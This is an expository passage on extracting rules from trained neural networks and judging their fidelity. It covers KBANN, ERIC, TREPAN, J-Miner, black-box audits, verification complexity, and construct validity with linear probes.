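The study of 427 game players by Hooshyar and colleagues includes a full table of extracted rules, so one can try these measures on a network trained on data from real people. The network used nine counts for each player, including pieces of cheese collected, arrows used to steer the mouse, and collisions with walls, to predict whether the player's final score was high or low. The score was high for 364 players.

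The theory they built into the network has three rules. A high score requires both computational-thinking concepts and computational-thinking skills. The concepts depend on conditionals ("if" instructions) and loops (repeated instructions). The skills depend on debugging, simulating a solution, and using functions, which save a pattern of moves for reuse. In the network that KBANN built from these rules, the two named hidden units are called CT_concepts and CT_skills, and the three unlabelled ones head1, head2 and head3. After training, the rule for a high score was:

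$$4.638 < 2.417 \times \text{number active of \{head2, head3\}} + 2.005 \times \text{CT\_skills} + 1.767 \times \text{head1} + 0.825 \times \text{CT\_concepts}$$

Hooshyar and colleagues take this as evidence that the network follows their theory. In their reading, it predicts a high score for players who are good at the concepts, the skills and whatever the other heads represent. They add that skills matter more than concepts because CT_skills has the larger weight.

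They don't work out which combinations of hidden units are enough for a high score. If every hidden unit is either on or off, these combinations can be found by simple addition.

| Active units | Sum | Above 4.638? |
|---|---|---|
| head2, head3 | 4.833 | Yes |
| CT_skills, CT_concepts | 2.830 | No |
| CT_skills, CT_concepts, head1 | 4.597 | No |
| head2, CT_skills | 4.421 | No |
| head2, CT_concepts, head1 | 5.009 | Yes |

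Activating the two unlabelled heads, head2 and head3, is enough for a high score, but activating both named constructs is not, even with head1 active. Checking all 32 combinations shortens the rule: the score is high if head2 and head3 are both active, or if one of them is active together with at least two of CT_skills, CT_concepts and head1. The theory's top rule, that concepts and skills together give a high score, therefore no longer holds in the trained network, and the named constructs aren't necessary for a high score either.

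The short rule treats CT_skills and CT_concepts alike, although the weight on CT_skills is 2.4 times the weight on CT_concepts. For each unit, there are 16 possible combinations of the other four. Switching CT_skills, CT_concepts or head1 changes the prediction in four of them, and switching head2 or head3 changes it in eight. Skills therefore matter more than concepts when measured by weight, but not when measured by how often switching an on/off unit changes the prediction. Skills could still matter more among the real players, because some combinations will be much more common than others, or if the units had graded activations.

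The two heads exceed the threshold by only 0.2, and the other three units fall short of it by only 0.04, so slightly different training could have reversed either result. With a logistic output, the activations would be 0.55 and 0.49, both close to the undecided value of 0.5. But the two named constructs alone are so far from the threshold that no small adjustment would change their result.

It is harder to tell when the hidden units themselves become active, because this depends on how the researchers scaled the inputs. The 2023 preprint doesn't state the scaling. The tables in the published version, *Augmenting Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Educational Knowledge* (Hooshyar, Azevedo and Yang, 2024), give the same rules and the raw range of each count, but these don't show how the inputs were scaled. One entry includes the letters "nt", which probably stand for "number true", the count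 in MofN's weighted rules. That would suggest inputs between 0 and 1.

On that scale, however, CT_skills could never become active. Its positive weights are 2.632 for debugging, 2.343 for simulation, 1.079 for functions, 0.452 for big pieces of cheese and 0.207 for small ones. They add up to 6.7, which is below the threshold of 8.5. The table below gives the same calculation for all five units. Its last column instead uses raw counts for an imaginary player who collected 63 small and 2 big pieces of cheese with 82 arrows and did nothing else. These counts are close to the averages for all players.

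| Unit | Threshold | Largest possible sum with inputs from 0 to 1 | Sum for the imaginary player with raw counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT_skills | 8.5 | 6.7 | 13.4 |
| CT_concepts | 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| head1 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| head2 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| head3 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 5.2 |

With inputs from 0 to 1, only CT_concepts can become active, and it does so exactly when the theory requires, for players who use both conditionals and loops. But it contributes only 0.825 to the output, so the network would never predict a high score. With logistic units, the output would still receive only about 2.0, less than half its threshold, even if every hidden unit had its highest possible activation at once. The real network can't have behaved like this, since it correctly predicted a high score for about 86% of the high scorers in the test data.

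Raw counts give believable predictions, but they change what the constructs mean. The imaginary player never debugged, simulated, or used a function, loop or conditional, yet the cheese alone activates both CT_skills and CT_concepts. Hooshyar and colleagues regard small cheese as a misleading clue, because players can collect a lot of it by steering at random. They criticise the ordinary networks for relying on it and conclude that the network with the theory does not, but on raw counts the extracted rules contradict that conclusion.

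A third common choice is to measure each input in standard deviations from its average. A player who is average on every input then has inputs of zero, which activate none of the five units, so the network predicts "low".

The weights support part of the researchers' interpretation. The largest weights into CT_concepts come from conditionals and loops, and the largest into CT_skills come from debugging, simulation and functions, as the theory requires, so training evidently preserved these links. By contrast, head2 and head3 have positive weights only for cheese and negative weights for all five activities that are relevant under the theory. Their incoming weights are nearly identical, so they will usually be active together, and together they are enough to produce a high score.

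The test results don't show that the theory made much difference to the predictions. The network with the theory predicted 84.7% of the test players correctly, and the ordinary network 83.5%. If the test set had 85 players, which would fit these percentages, the difference is one player. The study doesn't report the fidelity of the extracted rules, which would have been a useful check on the printed thresholds. Recording how often each hidden unit was active, and how often switching it changed the prediction, would answer most of the remaining questions.

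### Learned concepts in image networks

The game network had two named hidden units, but the hidden units in image networks normally have no names, and a single layer can contain hundreds of them. Researchers therefore first have to turn the activations into a manageable set of yes/no conditions.

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) did this for a convolutional network, a type of network widely used for images. The network moves small filters, called kernels, across the image. Each kernel responds to a particular pattern and produces a map of where and how strongly the pattern occurs. ERIC derives rules from these maps in five steps.

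1. Run the training images through the network and add up the absolute values in each kernel's map, which gives one number per kernel and image.
2. Average this number over all training images. The kernel counts as active for an image if its number is above the average.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the kernels' on/off states, and turn it into rules.
4. Merge rules where possible. For example, "A and B" and "A and not B" become "A" if both lead to the same answer.
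5. Look at the ten training images that activate a kernel most strongly and give the kernel a label.

Townsend and his co-authors used photographs of five kinds of road scene and trained a separate network for each of the ten possible sets of three. In the best case, with desert roads, forest roads and streets, the network was right for 94.7% of the test images and the rules for 90.3%. The 25 rules had about five conditions each and used at most 33 of the 512 kernels in the last convolutional layer. In the worst case, with driveways, forest roads and streets, the network's accuracy was 90.9% and the rules' was 69.6%. Townsend and colleagues show fidelity only in graphs, where it rises with the length of the rules.

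One of the rules is "if there is a crowd and no grass, then it is a street". This makes sense for a network that has only seen deserts, forests and streets, though it would be a poor rule for the world in general. In another rule, grass without trees indicates a desert road. This rule applies to a photograph of a forest road with few trees, which both the network and the rules misclassified as a desert road. The rule offers a plausible explanation for the error, something the MofN rules for DNA could rarely do.

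Yes/no conditions discard a lot of information. A kernel's total doesn't show where in the image the pattern was, and a total just above the average counts the same as one far above it. If ERIC extracts rules from several layers and chains them, more information is lost, accuracy falls with each added layer, and the rule set grows exponentially.

*Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ngan, Garcez and Townsend, 2022) applies ERIC to three binary classification tasks and limits the rules to three conditions.

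| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female face | 93.0% | 87.3% | 91.1% |
| Fluid around the lungs or healthy | 95.4% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
| COVID-19 or healthy | 98.6% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

The figures for the two X-ray tasks are averages over several networks. High fidelity is easier to reach with two answers than with three, and these researchers also used a training method that makes kernels respond more selectively to one class. Their networks were therefore probably easier to describe than ordinary ones.

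They then set the output of chosen kernels in the X-ray networks to zero, which they call muting. Accuracy held up with as many as 60–70% of the kernels muted at random. To test particular concepts, they grouped the kernels by the part of the chest that activated them. For fluid around the lungs, muting any one group never reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Accuracy did fall to that level when they muted both the kernels for the middle of the chest, including the heart, and the kernels for the area where the heart meets the diaphragm. The same thing happens in the pupil network with a threshold of 1.5, where each unit can make up for the loss of the other.

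One of the rules for COVID-19 includes a kernel that responds to image greyness. Greyness has no medical meaning here, but the COVID-19 and healthy images came from different collections, so it could easily help the network tell them apart. Ngan and colleagues reasonably regard the kernel as a warning sign. However, it belongs to a group of kernels without a clear anatomical region, and muting that whole group had a negligible effect on accuracy for COVID-19. A rule with very high fidelity can therefore include a kernel that the network performs about as well without. Muting is an imperfect test, though, because a kernel output of zero may seldom occur with real images.

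Geng, Xing and colleagues (*NEUROLOGIC*, 2025) extracted rules from ResNet50, a much larger image network that distinguishes 1,000 kinds of object. For each class, they chose the 15 hidden units with the largest average contribution (weight times activation) to the output. They set a cut-off for each unit and recorded which of the 15 were on for every training image of the class. Every pattern that occurred became a rule with 15 conditions.

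The rules classified 71.3% of images correctly and the network 76.1%, but Geng and colleagues don't report fidelity for this experiment. Each class had 236 patterns on average, or about 236,000 in total, far too many to read. A smaller network for handwritten digits had an average of 1,637 patterns per class, and the rules classified 89.4% of test images correctly, compared with 97.6% for the network. These rules gave no answer if an image matched the patterns of several digits, so part of the gap comes from undecided images. Choosing units by weight times activation also has the weakness that H2 illustrates, since a unit can contribute a lot to an output without ever changing the answer.

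To find out what the units respond to, Geng and colleagues hid parts of the images and checked which units switched off. They could then write some rules in words, such as "if there is a nose, ears and legs, then it is an English springer". This rule fits all 892 springer images they considered, but that count doesn't include images of other dog breeds, which also have noses, ears and legs. The hidden units may well respond to features specific to a springer's nose that the word "nose" leaves out. If so, the rule in words is much less precise than the rule in the network.

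### Learned concepts in language models

A later version of *NEUROLOGIC* covers language models and has a different way of choosing units. For each unit and class, it looks for the activation threshold t with the highest purity:

$$\text{purity}(t) = \text{share of the class at or above } t + \text{share of the other cases below } t$$

A threshold that separates the class perfectly has a purity of 2, and one that is no better than chance has a purity of 1. If 90% of sad messages are at or above the threshold and 80% of the others are below it, the purity is 1.7. The method keeps the units with the highest purity, collects their on/off patterns as before, and then fits a decision tree to shorten the rules. Purity is a refined version of activity because it measures how differently a unit behaves for the two groups, but it doesn't show whether the unit affects the answer.

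This version produces much shorter rules. On the artificial task and the breast cancer task from the ECLAIRE experiments, Geng and colleagues report fidelities of 90.3% and 92.7%, one or two percentage points below ECLAIRE's. Their method used only about 11 and 6 rules, compared with ECLAIRE's 87 and 48. The rules averaged seven conditions on the first task and four on the second.

The main test was a language model with 66 million parameters that sorts Twitter posts into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. Rules from the first of its six layers classified 38.9% of posts correctly, while rules from the last layer reached 80.58%, almost the same as the model's own 80.59%. The last layer produced 114 rules, with four to six conditions on average, depending on the emotion. The study doesn't report fidelity, which is how often the rules and the model give the same answer, so they could disagree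 on as many as almost 39% of posts despite their similar accuracy.

The conditions in these rules are numbered hidden units. Geng and colleagues translated them into words by masking one word of a post at a time and checking whether a rule stopped applying. In the last layer, the main rule for sadness depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression". In the first two layers, it depended mostly on words such as "the", "i" and "of", and on their position in the sentence. A list of the words found for sadness identified sad posts with an F1 score of 0.50, compared with 0.30 for a standard dictionary of emotional words. F1 combines the share of sad posts found with the share of flagged posts that are sad (1 is perfect). The score of 0.50 suggests that the word list misses much of what the hidden units respond to.

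Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, avoid the translation by starting from hidden variables already named by words. They studied language models given extra training for one classification task, such as recognising spam or toxic comments. Their method has four steps.

1. At each word of the text and in each of several middle and late layers, estimate which words the model's hidden state favours. The tool for this, called the Jacobian lens, approximates how the remaining layers would transform the hidden state and then scores every word in the model's vocabulary.
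2. Keep the highest-scoring words and pool them over the whole text. Each word becomes a yes/no variable, which is on if the word appears anywhere in the pool. Words that name the task or the answers don't count.
3. Compare how often each variable is on when the model gives one answer and when it gives the other. Keep the 16 variables with the largest difference.
4. Fit a rule to the model's answers. One kind of rule combines at most five conditions with "and", "or" and "not". The other adds up a weight for each active variable and compares the total with a threshold.

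On six tasks with two possible answers each, weighted rules with 16 variables had an average fidelity of 88.8%, and a single variable gave 76.7%. Rules with at most five conditions averaged 86.0%. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the models in 50% to 57% of cases. The fidelity of the weighted rules varied by task, from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for text messages. Fidelity was again lower where the model was wrong, with the weighted rules reproducing 66.2% of its 281 errors. This is much higher than the 10% and 31% for MofN on DNA, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

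Each variable is named after a word, but only about a tenth of all activations come from a text that contains that word. Gao and colleagues therefore treat the names as labels for internal events, without assuming that they have their ordinary meaning. For example, in the text "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the word "soooo" turns on the variable "amazing". The negative weights of "bad" and "worse" outweigh the positive weight of "amazing", and the rule correctly predicts that the model will classify the text as negative.

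These weights belong to the fitted rule, not the language model. A large weight shows that a variable helps predict the model's answer, but the model might not use that variable. To test this, Gao and colleagues took the active variable that contributed most to the rule's total and deleted the words that had activated it from the text. The model's own score moved in the direction the rule predicted 12 percentage points more often than after deleting the same number of random words.

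In one toxic comment, the variable "hate" was on because of "dark" and "shameless". Deleting these two words changed the model's answer to "not toxic", while deleting two random words did not. But the deletion also switched off three other variables. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the test shows that the words affect the model's answer, but not which hidden variable is responsible.

They also trained a small separate model to predict the 16 variables from the text alone, and used its predictions in the unchanged rule. The small model got all 16 variables right for only 18.4% of texts and averaged 3.7 wrong variables per text. The rule's fidelity to the language model still rose, from 88.8% with the real variables to 91.1% with the predicted ones, because most of the errors moved the rule's total towards the language model's answer.

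## Rules learned from the network's answers alone, and what fidelity measures

Surrogate rules are learned from a network's answers alone. For the pupil network, one such rule is "if A and B, then pass", which gives the same answer as the network for all 16 possible pupils.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, which builds a decision tree that imitates a trained network. An ordinary tree-learning program soon runs short of examples, because every question in the tree divides them further. In one of the paper's datasets, which covers 303 heart patients, four questions that each halved the group would leave only about 19 patients for choosing the fifth. But a trained network can supply an answer for any case, so TREPAN generates as many extra cases as it needs. Craven and Shavlik therefore call the network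 an oracle.

The tree grows as follows:

1. Run the training examples through the network and replace the true answers with the network's.
2. Pick the branch end where another question could increase fidelity the most. At the start, this is the root of the tree.
3. Invent cases that would reach this point, until there are at least 1,000 including the training examples. Each invented case has to satisfy the conditions higher up the branch. Its other values are random draws from the values in the training data.
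4. Find the yes/no question that best separates the cases by the network's answer, then try to improve it by adding conditions. For example, "2 of {a, b}" can become "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}".
5. Look at the two new branch ends. If practically all cases at one of them have the same answer, it becomes a final answer. Otherwise it joins the queue for step 2.
6. Stop when the queue is empty or the tree has 15 questions.

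The score in step 2 is

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the share of all cases that arrive at branch end n. A branch end with 40% of the cases and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04. One with only 10% of the cases but a fidelity of 50% scores 0.05, so it gets the next question.

In step 5, Craven and Shavlik require 95% confidence that at least 95% of the cases at a branch end have the same answer. Fifty-two cases, all with the same answer, are enough according to a formula in Craven (1996), *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*. TREPAN needs only one question for the pupil network, "at least 2 of {A, B}?", after which both branch ends are pure.

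In step 3, TREPAN draws each input's value separately, so it can generate impossible cases, such as a seven-year-old with a driving licence. Craven reduces this problem by re-estimating the values in parts of the tree where the training examples look significantly different.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of US Congress members from their votes. All figures are averages over test examples.

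| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | Fidelity | Questions in the TREPAN tree | Questions in an ordinary tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

The ordinary trees come from C4.5, a standard program that learns from the true answers. They were less accurate than TREPAN's on every task, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. But TREPAN's questions are longer. Its promoter trees contained 23.8 conditions on average, compared with 11.2 for the C4.5 trees.

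For his thesis, Craven raised the limits to 31 questions and at least 10,000 cases per question. Fidelity on promoters rose from 85.7% to 89.1%, but the average number of conditions a reader has to get through rose from about 24 to 106.

### The argument from fidelity

A surrogate with high fidelity is often taken as an account of how the network decides. Spelled out, the argument is:

- The rules give the same answer as the network in nearly all tested cases.
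- The tested cases are like the ones in which people will use the network.
- Models that give the same answers base them on the same inputs, combined in the same way.
- Therefore, the rules show how the network decides.

Agreement with the network is easy to measure. Craven measures it on real examples held back from TREPAN, so common kinds of case count for more than rare ones. The problem is the assumption that matching answers have the same basis, which no amount of agreement on such examples can establish.

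*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that an explanation can have perfect fidelity yet use an input that the model ignores. In its example, two inputs always have the same value. The model outputs "yes" if the second input is at least zero, and the explanation outputs "yes" if the first one is, so they agree in every case that occurs. Only an artificial case in which the two inputs differ could reveal the mistake.

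They then tested the idea on 41 law students, using data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They built a model that used race and gender to predict who would flee or reoffend, but ignored earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They also built several explanations of the model, and showed each student either the model itself or one of the explanations.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
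|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The percentages are rough, with only about ten students per row, but the gap between 10% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. Fidelity scores barely helped the students, because the explanation that hid race and gender scored only 0.7 points below the one that included them. Such substitutions are common because variables are often correlated, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019).

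TREPAN has some protection against this because it draws inputs separately. It therefore generates cases in which the twin inputs differ, and the network's answers to those cases show which one matters. Drawing inputs separately acts here as a crude intervention on the inputs, although it looked like a defect in step 3. However, testing on real examples doesn't measure whether the extracted tree uses the right input, and the network's answers to impossible cases may be erratic.

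The other hard case is a network that makes few errors, when the errors are what somebody wants explained. Let a be the network's accuracy, r the agreement where it is right and w the agreement where it is wrong. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = a \times r + (1 - a) \times w$$

If a network is right 99% of the time, a list of the true answers has r = 1 and w = 0, so its fidelity is 99% even though it explains none of the network's errors. The rules Towell and Shavlik extracted from their DNA networks had a milder form of this problem.

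Craven and Shavlik don't report how often the tree repeats the network's errors, but one can calculate it from their table. Each task has two possible answers, so whenever tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is right. On promoters they disagree in 14.3% of cases, and the network is 3 points more accurate. The network alone is therefore right in about 8.65% of all cases, and the tree alone in 5.65%. Since the network is wrong in 9.4% of cases, the tree repeats only about 40% of its errors. The same calculation gives 58% for protein coding, 83% for votes and 90% for heart disease. The larger promoter trees in Craven's thesis repeat about 59%, so some of their extra conditions seem to capture the network's mistakes.

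A single fidelity figure does not show these differences. A reader who wants to explain errors needs w and the number of errors on which it is based.

### A close copy that predicts badly

A surrogate can also miss what the network does well. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studied this with networks that predict a number, such as a price, and with the simplest kind of surrogate, a weighted sum of the inputs. Fidelity here is the R² between the surrogate's predictions and the network's, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a network, a linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions, and a linear model fitted to the true values.

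| Dataset | Surrogate's fit to the network | Network's fit to the truth | Plain linear model's fit to the truth | Surrogate's fit to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The artificial data follow x sin x, a wavy curve that no straight line can describe, so they only check that the score works. On the insurance data, the surrogate's fit of 0.92 leaves out 8% of the variation in the network's predictions. That is about as large as the network's whole advantage over the plain linear model, which is 9 points of R².

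This does not explain why the surrogate did worse than the plain linear model, although Eshbaugh's discussion seems to suggest it does. Both are weighted sums, so both miss anything the network learned that a weighted sum can't express. The surrogate may have copied the network's systematic errors. But if all the scores came from exact fits to the same cases, correcting those errors with another weighted sum would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98, which seems implausibly high. Part of the surrogate's shortfall probably comes from how the models were fitted or tested.

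A third experiment used house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the top and bottom tenths. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle and top groups, but it predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle group and somewhat better in the top group. This reversal happened because the network predicted prices less accurately in the top group, not because the surrogate copied it more closely there.

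Such losses are not inevitable. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations back into predictors and finds that the gap to the original model is small on its datasets. The loss has to be measured for each surrogate by comparing its answers with the true answers as well as the network's.

### The cost of checking every input

Fidelity on a sample also can't show that a rule never fails. If a rule set agrees with a network in all 300 randomly chosen cases, one can be 95% confident that they disagree in less than about 1% of cases from the same source, but even 1% may be far too much for a safety rule.

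Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, asks how hard it is to make sure that a rule holds for every possible input. The answer uses three classes of yes/no problems:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly. An example is whether some setting of true and false satisfies a logical formula, since the setting itself is the proof.
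- co-NP contains the problems where every "no" has such a proof. Whether a rule always holds is one of them, because a single counterexample refutes it.

Wurm proves that checking a rule is co-NP-complete for networks with rectified linear units. The result covers ordinary if-then rules, M-of-N rules, and rules of the form "if this input goes up, the output never goes down". It means that one can quickly translate every other problem in co-NP into this one, so a method that checked all such rules quickly would also solve every problem in co-NP and NP quickly. Most computer scientists believe that is impossible.

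The main step of the proof translates logical formulas into networks. For any formula of a certain standard form, Wurm builds a network whose output reaches 1 exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds only if no inputs satisfy the formula, so any method that can check the rule can also determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

This applies to the worst case. The pupil network takes 16 checks, and many real networks may be far easier than the ones in the proof. Decision trees can be hard to check too. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), deciding whether one decision tree always gives the same answer as a given collection of trees is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP.

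*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of a yearly competition for programs that check properties of networks. Every problem has a time limit, a correct result earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. A typical problem is whether a network that classifies digits gives the same answer for all images very close to a particular one, a much smaller region than an extracted rule usually covers. Even so, the organisers write that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

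Wurm also shows that, however fast the computer, no finite set of if-then or M-of-N rules can determine the exact numerical output of such a network unless that output is constant. Wherever the output changes with the input, one can shift it slightly without breaking any rule. This limit does not apply to yes/no answers, and the single question about A and B describes the pupil network completely.

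### Audits without the weights

Despite these problems, surrogates are useful because they need only a model's predictions. They work on any kind of model, including commercial ones that outsiders can use but not inspect. Craven applied TREPAN to groups of 20 networks that jointly diagnosed faults in telephone lines, with about 10,800 weights and thresholds per group. Trees with an average of 9.5 questions matched the groups' answers in 89.3% of cases. Extracting rules directly from that many weights would have been much less practical.

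For some purposes, behaviour is also all that matters. A hospital may want to know whether a model underestimates the risk for older patients with high blood pressure. An underestimate puts those patients in danger whichever hidden units are responsible.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested this kind of audit on models that predict death or disability after a stroke. They trained eight models of four types on data from a large clinical trial and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. For example, a copy might underestimate the risk in one group of patients or treat a known risk factor as protective. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra then examined every model three times. It could run calculations and get predictions, but it had no access to the weights and was not told about the flaws.

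The audit found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. Its surrogates had an average R² of 0.976 with the models' predictions, and 0.941 for the neural networks, which were the hardest to imitate. When Liu and Yang repeated the audit on two of the networks with access to the weights, the average R² rose only from 0.947 to 0.951, so the weights barely improved the description of what these networks predict.

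The audit was much worse at avoiding false alarms. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the reports described something that was not in the model. A plain script also found all 24 flaws, although the people who wrote it knew what kinds to look for. The surrogates have a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in as an explanation, so they are better thought of as tools for finding places to test on the model itself.

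An audit like this can also reduce the danger of twin inputs, if the auditor asks about the right inputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more participants explore their bail model by asking questions such as how it treats defendants of different races, and only one participant trusted it.

### Rule count and fidelity in graph classifiers

Larger rule sets usually match the network's answers more closely, but the choice of conditions can matter more than the number of rules. Recent work shows this for graph classifiers, which are networks whose input consists of items and the links between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule.

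A rule's conditions may not describe anything real. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LogicXGNN*, examined an earlier method, GraphTrail, whose rules refer to fragments of molecules. On one dataset, none of the fragments was chemically valid, so no molecule contained them and the rules gave every molecule the same answer. The rules still scored 50%, because the measure weights both classes equally and that answer was always right for one of them. LogicXGNN, which takes its fragments from real molecules, scored 85.3%.

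In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) compared LogicXGNN with their own method on networks that use the words in scientific papers and the citations between them to sort the papers by topic. Both methods used decision trees with the same maximum depth.

| Dataset | Method | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (2,708 papers) | LogicXGNN | 318 | 78.6% |
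| Cora (2,708 papers) | New method | 77 | 90.7% |
| Citeseer (3,327 papers) | LogicXGNN | 445 | 76.6% |
| Citeseer (3,327 papers) | New method | 72 | 83.5% |

The new method produces at most about a quarter as many rules, with higher fidelity, because of the conditions its rules use. For each paper, it finds a smallest set of words, in the paper itself or in papers up to two citations away, that is enough to determine the network's answer. Each condition then tests whether a particular word is in that set and how many citations away it is.

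Finding the set requires the network's weights, so these are not surrogate rules in the strict sense. It also requires the network's answer, because the words are chosen to secure that answer. The conditions therefore contain information about the answer before the decision tree is trained, which makes high fidelity easier to reach. Applying one of the 77 rules to a new paper would require running the network on it first.

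## When a hidden variable deserves the name of a construct

A hidden unit's name can be misleading. In the programming game, for example, when the inputs were raw counts, a player could activate CT_skills just by collecting cheese. Psychologists have long had the same problem with their tests. A questionnaire with "anxiety" in its title may measure something else, and nobody can observe anxiety directly to check.

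### Construct validity in psychology

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the standard treatment of this problem. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". An employer who uses a test with blocks to select workers only needs to know whether the scores predict good work. Someone who says that a test measures anxiety has no such outcome to compare the scores with and needs indirect evidence. The researcher uses a theory to predict how anxious people differ from others, then checks whether the test scores follow that pattern.

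In their invented example, scores on "test X" have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would dislike failing too. Further results favour anxiety:

- The scores correlate at 0.45 with how tense the students' friends think they are.
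- They correlate at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair the students' thinking.
- They correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale.
- They have almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, although ambition should be related to these.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to observations and to other constructs. Whether a test deserves its name depends on its place in this network, so people who hold different theories can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. If one psychologist counts only open attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same result may convince the second that a test measures aggression and the first that it measures something else. The name also remains provisional, because a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to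 be 'correct'".

A high correlation can count against a test. Cronbach and Meehl would be suspicious of an intelligence question that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren, because a correlation that high would leave little room for differences in intelligence between children of the same age.

A hidden variable named after a psychological construct may not be a valid measure of it. Schimmack's *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists five kinds of evidence for validity, including whether people go through the expected mental steps when they answer. Psychologists can usually only infer these steps, but networks are easier to examine because anyone with access to one can record and change every activation.

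### Four claims behind one name

Suppose somebody calls a hidden variable "motivation". The name implies at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Meaning | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Decodability | One can predict motivation from the activations | Train a small model on the activations and test it on new cases |
| Specificity | The variable responds to motivation and to little else | Change something else and keep motivation the same |
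| Use | The network's answers depend on the variable | Change the variable inside the network |
| Generality | The name fits cases that played no part in choosing it | Try other groups, wordings or languages |

The pupil network shows how a construct can be decodable but unused. Let C mean that a pupil checks their own answers and D that they plan their revision, and suppose a psychologist says that a pupil has good study habits if at least one of these is true. H2 is active for exactly these pupils, so one can read study habits from the hidden layer without any errors. One can almost read them from the single number that the output unit compares with its threshold of 2.5:

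| H1 | H2 (study habits) | Sum at the output | Prediction | Pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Fail | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | Pass | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | Pass | 3 |

The rule "good study habits if the sum is above 1" is right for 15 of the 16 pupils, and "good study habits if the sum is 2 or 5" is right for all of them. But study habits don't influence any prediction, because H2 never changes the answer.

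Correlations in real data would make this harder to notice. If the pupils with both A and B were also the ones with good study habits, H2 would predict the network's answers perfectly, even though switching it off would change none of them.

### Probes and control tasks

The usual test of decodability is a linear probe. A researcher runs labelled cases through the network, records the activations h₁ to hₙ of one layer, and leaves the network unchanged. The probe then learns weights w and a constant b for the score

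$$s = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

so that cases with the construct get higher scores than cases without it. A common measure of success on new cases is the AUROC, the probability that a random case with the construct scores higher than a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A probe can succeed by learning the task itself, especially if it is a flexible model with its own hidden layer. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this in ELMo, an early language model, using probes trained to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from a set of 45 tags. The control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. These tags have no grammatical meaning, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The paper defines selectivity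 as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer could have reached much of its accuracy by memorising words. Selectivity can also change our conclusion about where a network represents something. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4) than on the first (26.0).

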